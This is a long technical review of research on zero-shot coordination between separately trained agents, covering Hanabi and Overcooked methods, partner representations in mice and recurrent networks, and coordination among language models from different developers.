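The gap between self-play and cross-play scores, SP − XP, is informative because both scores come from the same agents doing the same task. Incompetence lowers both, but a private convention lowers only the cross-play score. Such conventions have appeared in the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and together try to play the cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found an agent that hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card".

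A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't guarantee good cooperation, because agents can be equally poor with everyone. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. In one kitchen, a method with a gap of only 5 scored 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play. Another method had a gap of 33 but scored 193 and 160, so its agents are clearly better partners.

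### The lever game

Hu and colleagues used a simple game to show why separately trained agents fail. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. If the choices differ, the players get nothing.

A pair that trains together can settle on any of the nine better levers and earn 1.0. These levers are interchangeable, so separate runs often settle on different ones. Two agents from different runs match with probability 1/9, for an expected score of 0.11. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, but ordinary self-play is designed to maximise the score of the pair that trains together, so it doesn't favour that lever.

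The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner might choose it too. If the partner does so with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, the 0.9 lever earns 0.9q on average and any other lever earns (1 − q)/9. The 0.9 lever is therefore better when q is above about 0.11. Expected scores for the possible pairings are:

| | Partner has settled on a 1.0 lever | Partner chooses the 0.9 lever |
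|---|---|---|
| **Agent has settled on a 1.0 lever** | 0.11 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses the 0.9 lever** | 0 | 0.9 |

Choosing a training method is a coordination game between designers. Agents trained to pick the 0.9 lever always coordinate with agents trained the same way, but never with agents trained by self-play.

### Removing arbitrary choices

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, prevents agents from relying on distinctions that a stranger could not share. It works as follows:

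1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, one can swap any of the 1.0 levers. In Hanabi, one can swap the colours.
2. In each training episode, the program gives each agent its own random relabelling. What one agent sees as lever 3, the other may see as lever 7.
3. The agents play and learn from the shared reward as usual.

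Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ, whereas ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Under other-play, an agent that always chooses "lever 3" matches its partner one time in nine. The 0.9 lever stays the same under every relabelling, and in 30 runs the agents learned to choose it.

In Hanabi, other-play raised one standard learner's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, while its self-play score stayed at about 24. Twenty members of a board-game club also played with two agents, averaging 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

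Other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries, and agents can still form conventions that don't depend on them. One Hanabi agent, for example, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". If all ten levers gave a reward of 1.0, none would stand out, and other-play could do no better than chance. The attention-reading agents in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* are meant for cases like this.

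These Hanabi scores are now mostly of historical interest. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) nearly closed the two-player gap between self-play and cross-play by changing one setting of a standard independent learner, the weight of the bonus that many policy-gradient methods include to keep choices random. Raising this weight from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 and hardly changed the self-play score. With a small bonus, training reinforces whichever convention gains a lead by chance. A large enough bonus cancels these leads, so equally good actions stay equally likely. After training, the agents always take their most probable action, which avoids most of the harm that randomness would do to their play.

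But the bonus doesn't work everywhere. In a version of Cat and Dog where removing the wall costs 8, the agents earn 2 if Alice removes it and Bob guesses correctly, and 1 if she ends the game. If Bob guesses correctly with probability r, Alice can expect 20r − 18 from removing the wall, which is better than ending the game only if r is above 0.95. A bonus large enough to prevent private codes also makes Bob too unreliable, so the agents learned to end the game. In Yokai, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

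### Limiting what agents read into actions

Another approach restricts the meaning an agent can find in its partner's moves. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, began with a partner that plays at random. The rules require its hints to be true, but its choice of hint reveals nothing more. An agent trained with this partner can therefore learn to use only the literal content of hints. A second agent learns to play with the first, a third with the second, and so on up the levels. In principle every run should arrive at the same policies, since all start from the same random partner. When researchers trained the levels one after another, each agent picked up quirks of the fixed agent below it. Cui and colleagues avoided this by training all levels at once.

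Off-belief learning reaches a similar result by having an agent interpret past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them. Forkel and colleagues' version scored 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play in two-player Hanabi. It did less well in Yokai, where Chirra and colleagues list a cross-play score of 2.8, against 4.8 for other-play. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a simulator to generate imagined continuations of the game.

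### Training with varied partners

An agent can learn to cope with many conventions instead of avoiding them. Fictitious co-play trains several pairs by self-play and saves copies at different stages of training, which creates a pool of both beginners and experts. A new agent then learns to do well with the whole pool. However, the pool may lack the conventions that a stranger uses.

Kang and colleagues create more systematic variety with state blocking:

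1. The program picks a situation that agents have met in training, such as a cook standing in a particular spot, and subtracts a penalty from the reward when agents come close to it.
2. Partners that know which situation carries the penalty learn to do the task another way, perhaps by walking round the other side of the counter.
3. The main agent trains on the original reward, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners. It isn't told what they are avoiding.
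4. As training continues, the program less often blocks situations that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate.

The researchers tested this in several kitchens and in a task where four agents had to reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, so separate runs can easily disagree. The results, averaged over ten runs, include these (cross-environment cooperation is described below):

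| Method | Four goals: SP | Four goals: XP | Counter Circuit kitchen: SP | Counter Circuit kitchen: XP | Coordination Ring kitchen: SP | Coordination Ring kitchen: XP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 990 | 77 | 158 | 32 | 287 | 41 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987 | 236 | 103 | 107 | 159 | 166 |
| Cross-environment cooperation | not tested | not tested | 82 | 52 | 203 | 175 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 | 246 | 168 | 333 | 316 |

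In Counter Circuit, leaving out the partners with blocked situations reduced the cross-play score from 168 to 38, while leaving out the copies of the agent itself reduced it to 69. The variety of partners seems to matter most, but the agent also needs practice with a partner that isn't avoiding anything.

A bigger pool of training partners can also lead a single agent to settle for a compromise that suits every partner only moderately well. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. There are 24 possible codes. Bob learns the true number after each of the 16 rounds, so he could work out the code during the game. But a single Bob increasingly failed to adapt as the pool of Alices he trained with grew.

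The remedy is to train several specialists. The program measures how similar two pairs are by dividing their combined cross-play score by their combined self-play score. If each pair scores 10 playing together and the two mixed pairings score 5 and 3, their similarity is 8/20, or 0.4. The program groups similar partners and trains one specialist for each group. During play, the agent estimates which group a new partner resembles and switches to that group's specialist. With ten unfamiliar partners, this agent matched or beat a single generalist in six of seven Overcooked kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen.

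### Training across many environments

Agents can get better at cooperating with strangers without training with any. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents only with copies of themselves but kept changing the task. In a simple example, two agents earn a reward while they stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, one agent can learn to always go up and the other to always go down, which fails when an agent that goes up is paired with another that does the same. If the starting positions and squares change in every episode, no fixed route works, and an agent does better if it considers where its partner is going. Paired with strangers on a layout they had never seen, these agents scored 0.931, while perfect responses would have scored 0.955. Agents without memory could not learn the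 task.

The researchers then built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different Overcooked kitchens. They excluded five standard layouts from it, but agents trained on its kitchens still did better in cross-play on those layouts than agents trained on them directly. On 100 new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen with fictitious co-play or another method scored zero.

Kang and colleagues' results are less favourable to cross-environment cooperation. In cross-play, fictitious co-play beat it in three of the four kitchens they compare in detail, and state blocking beat both in all four. Differences in training length may explain some of the disagreement, since Jha and colleagues trained every method for 3 billion steps, while Kang and colleagues trained cross-environment cooperation for 3 billion and fictitious co-play for only 30 million. State blocking also had the advantage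 of training in the test kitchens, with settings tuned to each. It remains unclear which approach is better for a known kitchen, but only varying the environment has been shown to help much in unknown ones.

### Tests with people

People are particularly informative partners for testing an agent because they took no part in its training. Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two difficult kitchens. Cross-environment agents, which had not trained in either kitchen, scored higher with these participants than fictitious co-play agents did, but lower than agents trained with E3T. That method trains an agent in the test kitchen with a partner that sometimes acts at random. Yet participants rated the cross-environment agents as more adaptive and less frustrating than the others, and collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned to get out of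 the way, even when doing so lowered their score.

In Kang and colleagues' study, 40 people each played 35 one-minute episodes without knowing which method had produced their partner. Partners produced by state blocking had the highest scores in all five kitchens, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork. The study of specialists had no human participants.

An agent's good score with a person partly reflects the person's behaviour, because people adapt too. Someone who works around an agent that doesn't adapt can make it look cooperative. Collisions and ratings help detect this, and the agents trained for variety did well on both.

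### How independent are the partners?

Cross-play between agents trained with the same algorithm may not show how well they would cooperate with strangers. Every run might adopt the same habit, such as always moving clockwise, so the agents would score well together but be unable to cope with a partner that moves the other way. In the lever game, two other-play agents earn 0.9 together but nothing with a partner that has settled on a 1.0 lever. Wolski and colleagues found that different versions of the code make little difference, but this doesn't rule out a shared habit because all their agents used other-play.

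Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* that, in the standard set-up, separately trained agents learn in exact copies of the same simulator. Rescue robots from different manufacturers, however, would have learned from somewhat different models of a disaster zone. Agents trained in the standard way may coordinate poorly when their models differ, but the researchers improved coordination by training agents on imperfect versions of the task.

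Tests that pair different algorithms answer part of the objection:

- Kang and colleagues paired state-blocking agents with partners trained by five other methods. The agents had the highest average score, and often did better with these partners than the partners did with other runs of their own method.
- Jha and colleagues treated the choice of method as a game, much like the lever table above, with cross-play scores as payoffs. In a simulated population where successful methods spread, cross-environment cooperation or a version of it fine-tuned to one kitchen tended to take over.
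- *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) mixed ten standard learners with ten trained to be cautious about their partners in a small version of Hanabi. The standard learners' scores fell drastically from training to cross-play, and the cautious agents' scores fell less.

Even these partners have a lot in common. All the methods in Kang and colleagues' comparison use the same underlying learner, IPPO. In the study of specialists, the same training procedure produced both the unfamiliar partners and the pool that the specialists had learned from.

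Success with unfamiliar partners is better evidence of cooperative skill than success in self-play, and the less the partners have in common, the stronger the evidence. If agents from separate training runs play well together, they can't be relying on a code that one pair invented. If they were also trained with different algorithms, they are less likely to be relying on a habit peculiar to one method. The cross-environment agents' games with people provide the strongest evidence of the three, because the partners shared neither a training method nor a memorised kitchen. An agent that does well in those games must have learned something general about working alongside others, even if only to watch where they are going and keep out of their way.

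That skill may not extend to agreeing on a new convention during play. Overcooked V2, a newer version of the game, includes kitchens that require this. Chirra and colleagues compile scores for one of these kitchens, where agents trained by ordinary self-play score 145 with their own partner and −81 with strangers. Agents trained by other-play score −3 with strangers and those trained by fictitious co-play score 6, while policies written by language models score between 155 and 172.

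## What cooperating agents represent about their partners

An agent that plays well with strangers probably keeps track of where they are or how well they work, but researchers can't tell from its score what information its network holds. They can find out by recording the activity of the network's units (artificial neurons) and by switching some of them off. Most of the networks discussed here are recurrent, meaning they pass a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each time step to the next. Anything such an agent remembers about its partner within a game must be in the hidden state.

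### Decoding information and testing its use

The linear probe is a common tool. Researchers record hidden states in many episodes and fit a weighted sum of the units' activities that predicts a fact about the partner, such as its distance or speed. If the sum also predicts that fact in new episodes, the hidden state contains the information, but the policy may not use it. Suppose a network has two units with activities h₁ and h₂, the partner's distance equals 2h₁ − h₂, and the network chooses its action based only on h₁ + 2h₂. When the hidden state changes from (2, 1) to (4, 0), the probe's prediction rises from 3 to 8, but the sum that determines the action stays at 4.

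A partner model has to guide the agent's actions, so a successful probe isn't enough to establish one. To test whether the agent uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene. In an ablation, they silence units or remove a pattern of activity and observe which behaviour changes. They also need a control that removes a similar amount of activity elsewhere, since removing enough activity anywhere could make an agent play worse. Even a partner model that is proven to guide behaviour need not involve feeling, because a network could represent a partner's distress only to help predict the partner's next move.

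### Waiting for a partner

The most detailed evidence about the use of such representations comes from Jiang and colleagues, who gave mice and artificial agents versions of the same task. One mouse stood on each side of a clear divider. Each had a port to poke with its nose and a water spout at the other end of the chamber. Both received water if they poked within a set time of each other, and neither did if only one poked. Over 30 daily sessions, the researchers cut the time allowed from 3 seconds to 1.5 and then to 0.75. To estimate how often pokes would coincide by chance, they shuffled one mouse's record against the other's. After training, 76% of the 38 pairs did better than chance.

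As training went on, a mouse that arrived first also became more likely to wait near the port, without poking, until its partner came. Just before poking, the two often pushed their noses towards each other at the divider, and this behaviour more than doubled over training.

The artificial version took place on an 8 × 8 grid, with half of the grid for each agent. An agent could move in four directions or stay where it was, and it "poked" by entering the square that held its port. The ports moved to random squares after every success, so a pair couldn't succeed by repeating a fixed route. In the cooperative phase of training, the reward was

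reward = 4 × N(correct) − 0.5 × N(miss) − 0.1 × N(step)

N(correct) is the number of pokes that the partner matched within two time steps and that led to a drink, N(miss) is the number of unmatched pokes, and N(step) is the number of steps spent on anything except poking and drinking. An episode with 10 correct trials, 4 misses and 150 other steps would score 40 − 2 − 15 = 23. This formula favours waiting, because four steps of waiting subtract 0.4, less than the 0.5 subtracted for a miss, and a matched poke then adds 4.

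The agents learned to wait as well. They closed gaps of more than two steps before correct pokes, but not before misses or when each agent earned its reward alone. The researchers varied the conditions for both mice and agents:

| Change to the task | Mice | Artificial agents |
|---|---|---|
| No sight of the partner | Behind an opaque divider, fewer correct trials and more misses; waiting almost disappeared | Agents trained without the partner's position learned to poke and drink alone, but not to cooperate |
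| No need to cooperate | With a reward for each mouse's own pokes, coordination was no better than chance | With a reward for each agent's own pokes, coordination was much weaker, and removing the partner's position made no difference |
| Only one of the two has a reason to coordinate | A mouse that needed a matching poke from a partner that didn't did no better than chance | When one agent received random rewards, the pair never learned to coordinate |

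The mouse that had to match an indifferent partner could have earned water by copying it. Its failure suggests that success within 0.75 seconds requires both animals to adjust. The clear divider had holes near the ports, so the mice lost touch as well as sight when it was replaced with the opaque one. This makes the opaque divider a less specific test of the role of sight.

As with message channels, training agents without the partner's position is a better test than removing it after training, because the agents have a chance to learn another method. They could have learned to poke at regular intervals, for example, but they did not find any alternative.

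### How separate the agents were

The paired agents had separate networks of 256 recurrent units each, but their training histories were closely linked. Ten pairs spent 16 million time steps learning to poke and drink individually and another 16 million learning to cooperate. The researchers then mixed the pairs so that each agent met many partners. After this, the agents also cooperated with partners they had never met.

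The agents therefore succeeded with strangers after deliberate practice with varied partners, much as in the population methods used for Overcooked. The main text gives no cross-play score from before the mixing stage, so it's unclear how much the agents relied on habits specific to their original pairs. The 20 agents also had the same design and reward and learned in the same simulator. Agents that did more to close the gap with their partner tended to earn more with agents from other pairs. This behaviour accounted for about a quarter of the variation in reward (R² = 0.25), which fits the idea that waiting is a general skill.

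### Units that hold and units that proceed

After cooperative training, the partner's position accounted for more of the activity in an agent's network than before, and the agent's own position accounted for less. The increase is more informative than the mere presence of the partner's position, because both agents' coordinates were part of the input and even an untrained network would probably carry some trace of them. However, the same ten pairs went through both phases, so longer training might explain part of the increase.

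Jiang and colleagues then looked for units whose activity matched the decision an agent had to make. "Hold" units were most active when the agent was close to its port and its partner was far from its own. "Proceed" units were most active when both were close. The researchers ranked the units by how well they fitted these descriptions and set the activity of up to 40 of them to zero:

| Units silenced | Total pokes | Correct trials | Misses |
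|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed units | Fell by 73% | Fell | No increase |
| Hold units | Little change | Fell | Rose |
| Same number of random units | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Both ablations damaged cooperation. Agents without proceed units rarely poked, while those without hold units poked about as often as before but at the wrong moments. General damage to the network would not produce this pattern, and random ablations had little effect even when the researchers silenced enough units to match the variance of the task-related ones.

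The agents wait less reliably once they lose the units that register a distant partner, which is strong evidence that they have a partner model. But the model may be very simple. A hold unit tracks the difference between two distances, and the results can be explained without assuming that the network represents the partner as something that acts or has aims. An agent that had to meet a moving platform at the right moment might develop similar units.

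The evidence from the mice is less specific. Jiang and colleagues recorded 12,798 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a brain region involved in social decisions. Some neurons tracked the mouse's own position and others tracked its partner's. Behind the opaque divider, the share of neurons tracking the partner fell by 76%, while the share tracking the mouse's own position fell by 23%. Mice with a larger share of neurons tracking the partner cooperated better, but the share tracking their own position was unrelated to performance.

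When the researchers silenced the ACC for one second before a poke, the pair succeeded less often. Silencing it for one second after the poke had no effect on the trials that followed. This ties the region to the decision, but the method silenced ACC neurons generally, not just those that tracked the partner. The researchers acknowledge that the causal role of specific representations is still untested in mice, though they could test it directly in the artificial agents.

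### What an agent's value estimate predicts

Each agent also learned a value estimate, which predicts its future reward. In the cooperative phase, this estimate rose when the partner poked. Saying that the poke predicted reward for the agent itself fits the data better than saying that the agent had come to value its partner's action.

The timing rule explains why. If an agent is one step from its port when the partner pokes, it can poke on the next step and collect 2 points, then 2 more at the water spout. If it is five steps away, it can't arrive in time, and the partner's poke counts as a miss. The estimates were high when the agent was one or two steps from its port, but when it was farther away, they were no higher than in agents that had not learned to cooperate.

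In the phase where each agent worked alone, a partner's poke still brought the partner closer to its own reward but did nothing for the agent, and the agent's estimate stayed flat. If the estimate had registered the partner's success as such, it should have risen in this phase too. The training method also suggests that the estimate doesn't track the partner's success, since training adjusts it only to match the agent's own return.

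A rise in an agent's value estimate can't show whether the agent has feelings about its partner. The estimate doesn't measure pleasure, and it could be accurate whether or not the agent felt anything like anticipation.

### When partner models form

The agents in the nose-poke task received their partner's position directly. A partner's skill is harder to represent because an agent must infer it from what happens over time. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether ordinary recurrent networks learn to do this without any component designed for it.

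In the cooking game Overcooked, one cook learned while the other followed a fixed policy for either putting ingredients in the pot or serving the soup. Partners differed in how long they paused between actions, and a partner could be fast at one job and slow at the other. The learner could not see these speeds, but it had an extra action that set its partner's job. It was rewarded for deliveries and, at the start of training, also received temporary bonuses for the cooking steps that came before them.

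Knowing the partner's speeds can make a large difference. Suppose each job takes ten actions, and the partner acts every second time step when filling the pot but every ninth when serving. The learner acts every third step at either job. If the partner fills the pot and the learner serves, the jobs take 20 and 30 steps, so once both are under way the pair can deliver a soup about every 30 steps. If they swap jobs, serving takes 90 steps, so they can deliver a soup only about every 90 steps.

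In tests with new partners in five kitchens, the trained agent earned more than both a network without memory and a recurrent agent that had trained with only one partner. It also assigned jobs better, with partners spending more of their time on the job they did faster.

To find out what the agent remembered, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the partner's speed at each job from the agent's hidden state. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the agent gained experience of its partner. The researchers also trained agents with the same variety of partners but without the power to set the partner's job. Probes recovered much less from these agents, even less than from the agents trained with a single partner.

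This result fits with how reward trains a network to store information that improves its choices, since a partner's speed at each job matters most to an agent that assigns the jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues noticed something similar when they made the learner itself faster. It then needed its partner less, and its policy stopped depending on the partner's abilities. "Only when it matters" slightly overstates the contrast, though, because the probes improved during an episode even in agents that could not assign jobs.

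The agents trained with one partner had never needed to tell partners apart, yet probes found information about the partner's speed in their hidden states. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that an agent uses the information. A partner's speed affects what happens in the kitchen, so a network that remembers recent events will carry traces of that speed whether or not its policy uses them. A probe might also partly detect the agent's own decisions, such as assigning its partner to serve for most of the episode, rather than an estimate of speed. The comparisons rest on few networks, since the researchers kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen.

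Better evidence of use comes from an experiment in which the partner changed halfway through an episode. The agent began with a partner that was fast at filling the pot and slow at serving. After 300 time steps, the researchers replaced it with one that had the opposite strengths, without resetting the agent's memory. Deliveries slowed and then recovered, and the agent moved its new partner from mostly filling the pot to mostly serving. Its hidden state shifted too, towards the states it normally had with partners of the second kind. (The agent had met such changes in training, but at unpredictable times and in only half of the episodes.)

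The agent's choices clearly depended on how its partner worked, which trust-like behaviour also requires. But Mon-Williams and colleagues did not ablate the partner information, so the evidence linking the probe's results to the agent's behaviour is indirect. One could test the link by changing the hidden state along the probe's "slow at serving" direction and checking whether the agent reassigns its partner. The researchers suggest transplanting a hidden state from an earlier episode to see whether the agent adapts faster when it meets the same partner again.

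They also trained "blind" agents, which could observe only their own square, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Partners varied in how often they acted at random. With unfamiliar partners, blind agents that had trained with a variety of partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. An agent can apparently adapt to a partner it never sees, perhaps from how quickly the soup becomes ready. Performance is the only evidence here that the agents model their partners.

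### Activity shared between two networks

The work described so far examines the inside of one agent at a time. *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025) compared activity in two interacting brains or two interacting artificial networks. The study comes from the same laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) as the nose-poke experiments.

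The method looks for patterns of activity that rise and fall together in the two networks:

1. Record every unit in both networks at each time step, and rescale each unit's activity to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Calculate the covariance between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, which gives a matrix C.
3. Factor the matrix as C = W₁ΔW₂ᵀ, a singular value decomposition. The columns of W₁ and W₂ are matched pairs of patterns, one for each network, and the diagonal of Δ gives the covariance of each pair in descending order.
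4. Shift one recording in time by random amounts and repeat the calculation 10,000 times. Keep only the pairs of patterns that covary and correlate more strongly than in at least 97.5% of the shifted recordings.

The patterns that pass make up the shared subspace, and the remaining activity is unique to one network. For example, suppose each network has two units, and each unit has a covariance of 0.4 with both units in the other network. The strongest pair of patterns is then the sum of the two units in each network, scaled by 1/√2, with a covariance of 0.8. The difference between a network's two units doesn't covary with either unit in the other network, so it is unique to that network.

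In mice that interacted freely, the shared subspace accounted for about 30% of the activity in one type of prefrontal cortex neuron and about 5% in another. It disappeared when a divider separated the animals. Pairs that spent more time attacking had a larger shared subspace, so its size was not a sign of friendliness. This may be because fighting animals pay close attention to each other.

In the main artificial task, also a chase, an "explorer" earned rewards for visiting new squares on a 10 × 10 grid, and a "chaser" earned them mainly for colliding with the explorer. Each had its own network of 256 recurrent units and could see only nearby squares. The researchers also trained "non-social" control agents that could not see each other and had no special reward for collisions. The social agents had significantly more shared patterns than these controls. Shared patterns also appeared in three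 other environments, including the coin-collecting game Coins and a task in which contact rewarded both agents.

Zhang and colleagues found that neither similar input nor identical actions at the same time explained the shared activity patterns in social agents' networks. The patterns remained almost absent in non-social agents, even when these agents were given the same view of each other as social agents had, or a view of the whole arena. In the mice, coordinated movement accounted for only part of the shared activity, and some of the rest reflected what the partner was doing independently.

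To test whether the shared patterns mattered, the researchers removed the ten strongest from the chaser's activity before it reached the part of the network that selects actions. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, stayed farther away and kept it in view less of the time. Removing about the same amount of activity at random caused no significant decline.

The ablation shows that the chaser needs the information in those patterns. Zhang and colleagues conclude more broadly that shared dynamics help to drive social interaction. A simpler explanation is that a chaser and an explorer avoiding it both have to represent where the two agents are. Two networks that track the same positions will have correlated activity, so removing the correlated part from the chaser probably removes much of its information about its target.

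On this account, the correlation between the networks has no effect of its own. Another of Zhang and colleagues' results supports this. Social chasers were also better than non-social chasers at pursuing an agent that moved at random. That agent had no learned network whose activity could correlate with the chaser's, so successful pursuit doesn't depend on correlated networks.

### Synchrony between language models

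Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in conversation. They used six small open models from the Mistral and Llama families, all far behind the leading models of 2026, and formed 21 pairs, including six that matched a model with itself. The models played characters, each with its own background and a private goal, in negotiations, disagreements and everyday encounters. Each conversation lasted at most eight turns.

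At each turn, the researchers recorded the activity in every layer of a model just before it began its reply. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the partner's activity at its next turn, and tested the formula on other conversations. Its accuracy is R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For each layer of model A, they took the layer of model B that it predicted best, counted negative results as zero and averaged over A's layers:

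SyncR²(A → B) = average over A's layers of max(0, best R² for any layer of B)

The final score is the average of this figure and the corresponding one for B predicting A.

The synchrony score fell when a copy of one model read the conversation without being instructed to reply. It also fell sharply when the researchers tried to predict the partner's activity several turns later. Synchrony therefore depended on participation and timing, and a shared topic or similar networks could not fully explain it.

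However, a model's activity just before it replies probably contains information about what it will say. Its partner then reads that reply, so the partner's activity should be partly predictable from the model's. A passive reader has no reply to prepare, which would explain its lower score, and the reply matters less after several more turns. SyncR² might therefore measure how the content of a message passes from one model to the other. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prefer explanations in which each model represents or predicts its partner's mental state. They also report that a model's activity contained information about its partner's earlier emotions, which it could not see directly. These "emotions" are those of role-played characters, and the analysis tested whether the information could be decoded, not whether the model uses it.

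Pairs with higher synchrony also did better in the conversations, as judged by another language model. The correlations were 0.88 among Mistral pairs, 0.89 among pairs that mixed the two families and 0.99 among Llama pairs. But more capable models might follow instructions better, which could raise both their synchrony and their conversation scores. After the researchers controlled for this ability, the correlations fell to 0.81, 0.71 and 0.27. They still call the relationship significant, but with only six Llama pairs, a correlation of 0.27 can't be distinguished from zero.

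Synchrony was also higher when the characters had a closer relationship, which resembles findings in people. But the researchers assigned these relationships, so the models had not grown close through contact. Unlike the studies of mice and artificial agents, this one included no ablation, so the synchrony could be a by-product of successful conversation. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say a causal test is still needed. They call the term "neural synchrony" metaphorical and warn against treating their results as evidence of consciousness.

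### Common principles of cooperation

The two UCLA studies make larger claims. Jiang and colleagues refer to "conserved computational principles" behind cooperation in biological and artificial systems. Zhang, Phi and colleagues describe shared dynamics as a fundamental property of interacting neural systems. Weizhe Hong, a senior author of both studies, says in UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* that the principles of cooperation "transcend the boundary between biological and artificial intelligence".

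Mice and agents both learned to wait, both represented the partner's position, and both cooperated less when researchers interfered with the relevant activity. However, Jiang and colleagues designed the agents' task to match the mouse task, and success in either requires taking account of how far away the partner is. An agent following a hand-written rule such as "stay put if you are near your port and your partner isn't" would also hold and proceed. The similarities may therefore be better evidence of what the task demands than of a deeper likeness between brains and networks.

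That would still help researchers predict what any successful cooperator must represent. *Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation on the nose-poke task, applies the idea to design. It describes agents with two attention heads, components that select which parts of the input to process. Without instruction, one head came to specialise in the partner and the other in the surroundings. These agents coped better with new social situations than agents with one head or a standard image-processing network.

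Both research teams also acknowledge differences between the artificial agents and the mice. Artificial units don't correspond to the many types of neuron in a brain. Researchers can record a whole artificial network but only a small fraction of a mouse's brain. The agents receive each other's coordinates, so they have no reason to approach the divider or touch noses, and they didn't develop these behaviours.

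In mice, the ACC also plays a part in pain, emotional contagion and helping, so a mouse's cooperation could involve emotional processes that counting pokes would not reveal. Jiang and colleagues found artificial counterparts for the ACC's representation of the partner's position and of the decision to poke, but they did not look for a counterpart to its emotional functions.

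## Cooperation between language models from different developers

A large language model learns mostly by predicting text, and its developer then trains it further to follow instructions. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others do this separately, so models from different developers are independently trained in the strictest sense. But the developers draw on much of the same human writing, which includes examples of alphabetical order, textbook accounts of the prisoner's dilemma and many discussions of whom to trust. A reinforcement learner starts without any of this and has to form its conventions from reward. A language model can play an unfamiliar game as soon as it has read the rules, with no change to its parameters, so the conventions it starts with must come from its training or from the wording of the rules.

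Language models from different developers sometimes cooperate by independently choosing the same code. Hayler and colleagues had models from five developers write programs for Tiny Hanabi, a two-player card game in which each player makes one move. In one version, the first player can secure a reward of 8 with move B. It can also use moves A and C to tell its partner whether its card is a 1 or a 2, which earns 10 if the partner decodes the message correctly. The payoffs don't favour either code, yet programs by different models averaged 9.53 together because they usually matched A with 1 and C with 2. Older zero-shot methods cannot use the names of the moves and score only 8.

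Models from different developers also played much as people do in a guessing game that depends on what a partner could have shown but didn't. One player hints at a card in the other's hand by showing one of its own. If the first player could have shown an exact match for one card but shows something else, it is probably hinting at a different card.

### A signal with two natural meanings

In Cat and Dog, the words don't single out one code. Alice, who alone sees the animal, can signal it with her free but ambiguous light or remove the wall for a certain 5. If Bob always guesses, the average rewards are:

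| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice uses "on" for cat** | 10 | −10 |
| **Alice uses "on" for dog** | −10 | 10 |
| **Alice turns the light on whatever she sees** | 0 | 0 |
| **Alice removes the wall** | 5 | 5 |

Two agents with opposite conventions lose 10 every time. If both conventions are equally common, signalling to a stranger earns ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 on average. Alice would do better to end the game for 1, and better still to remove the wall.

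Hayler and colleagues explained the cross-play test to the models and asked them to do well in it. Five models then wrote programs covering both roles, with these average scores:

| Model | One program in both roles | Two programs by this model | Paired with other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
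| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| **Average** | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so Claude's −7.50 may be mostly bad luck. Gemini and GPT each used a single code nearly every time, and they had the worst scores with other models. Their codes were probably opposites, which would make them lose 10 whenever they were paired, while a model that varies its code averages about 0 with everyone.

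Many of the programs put the options in order and matched first with first, but they used different orders. Some put "on" before "off", which paired "on" with cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which paired "off" with cat. Sorting alphabetically would not give the same order for models working in different languages, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

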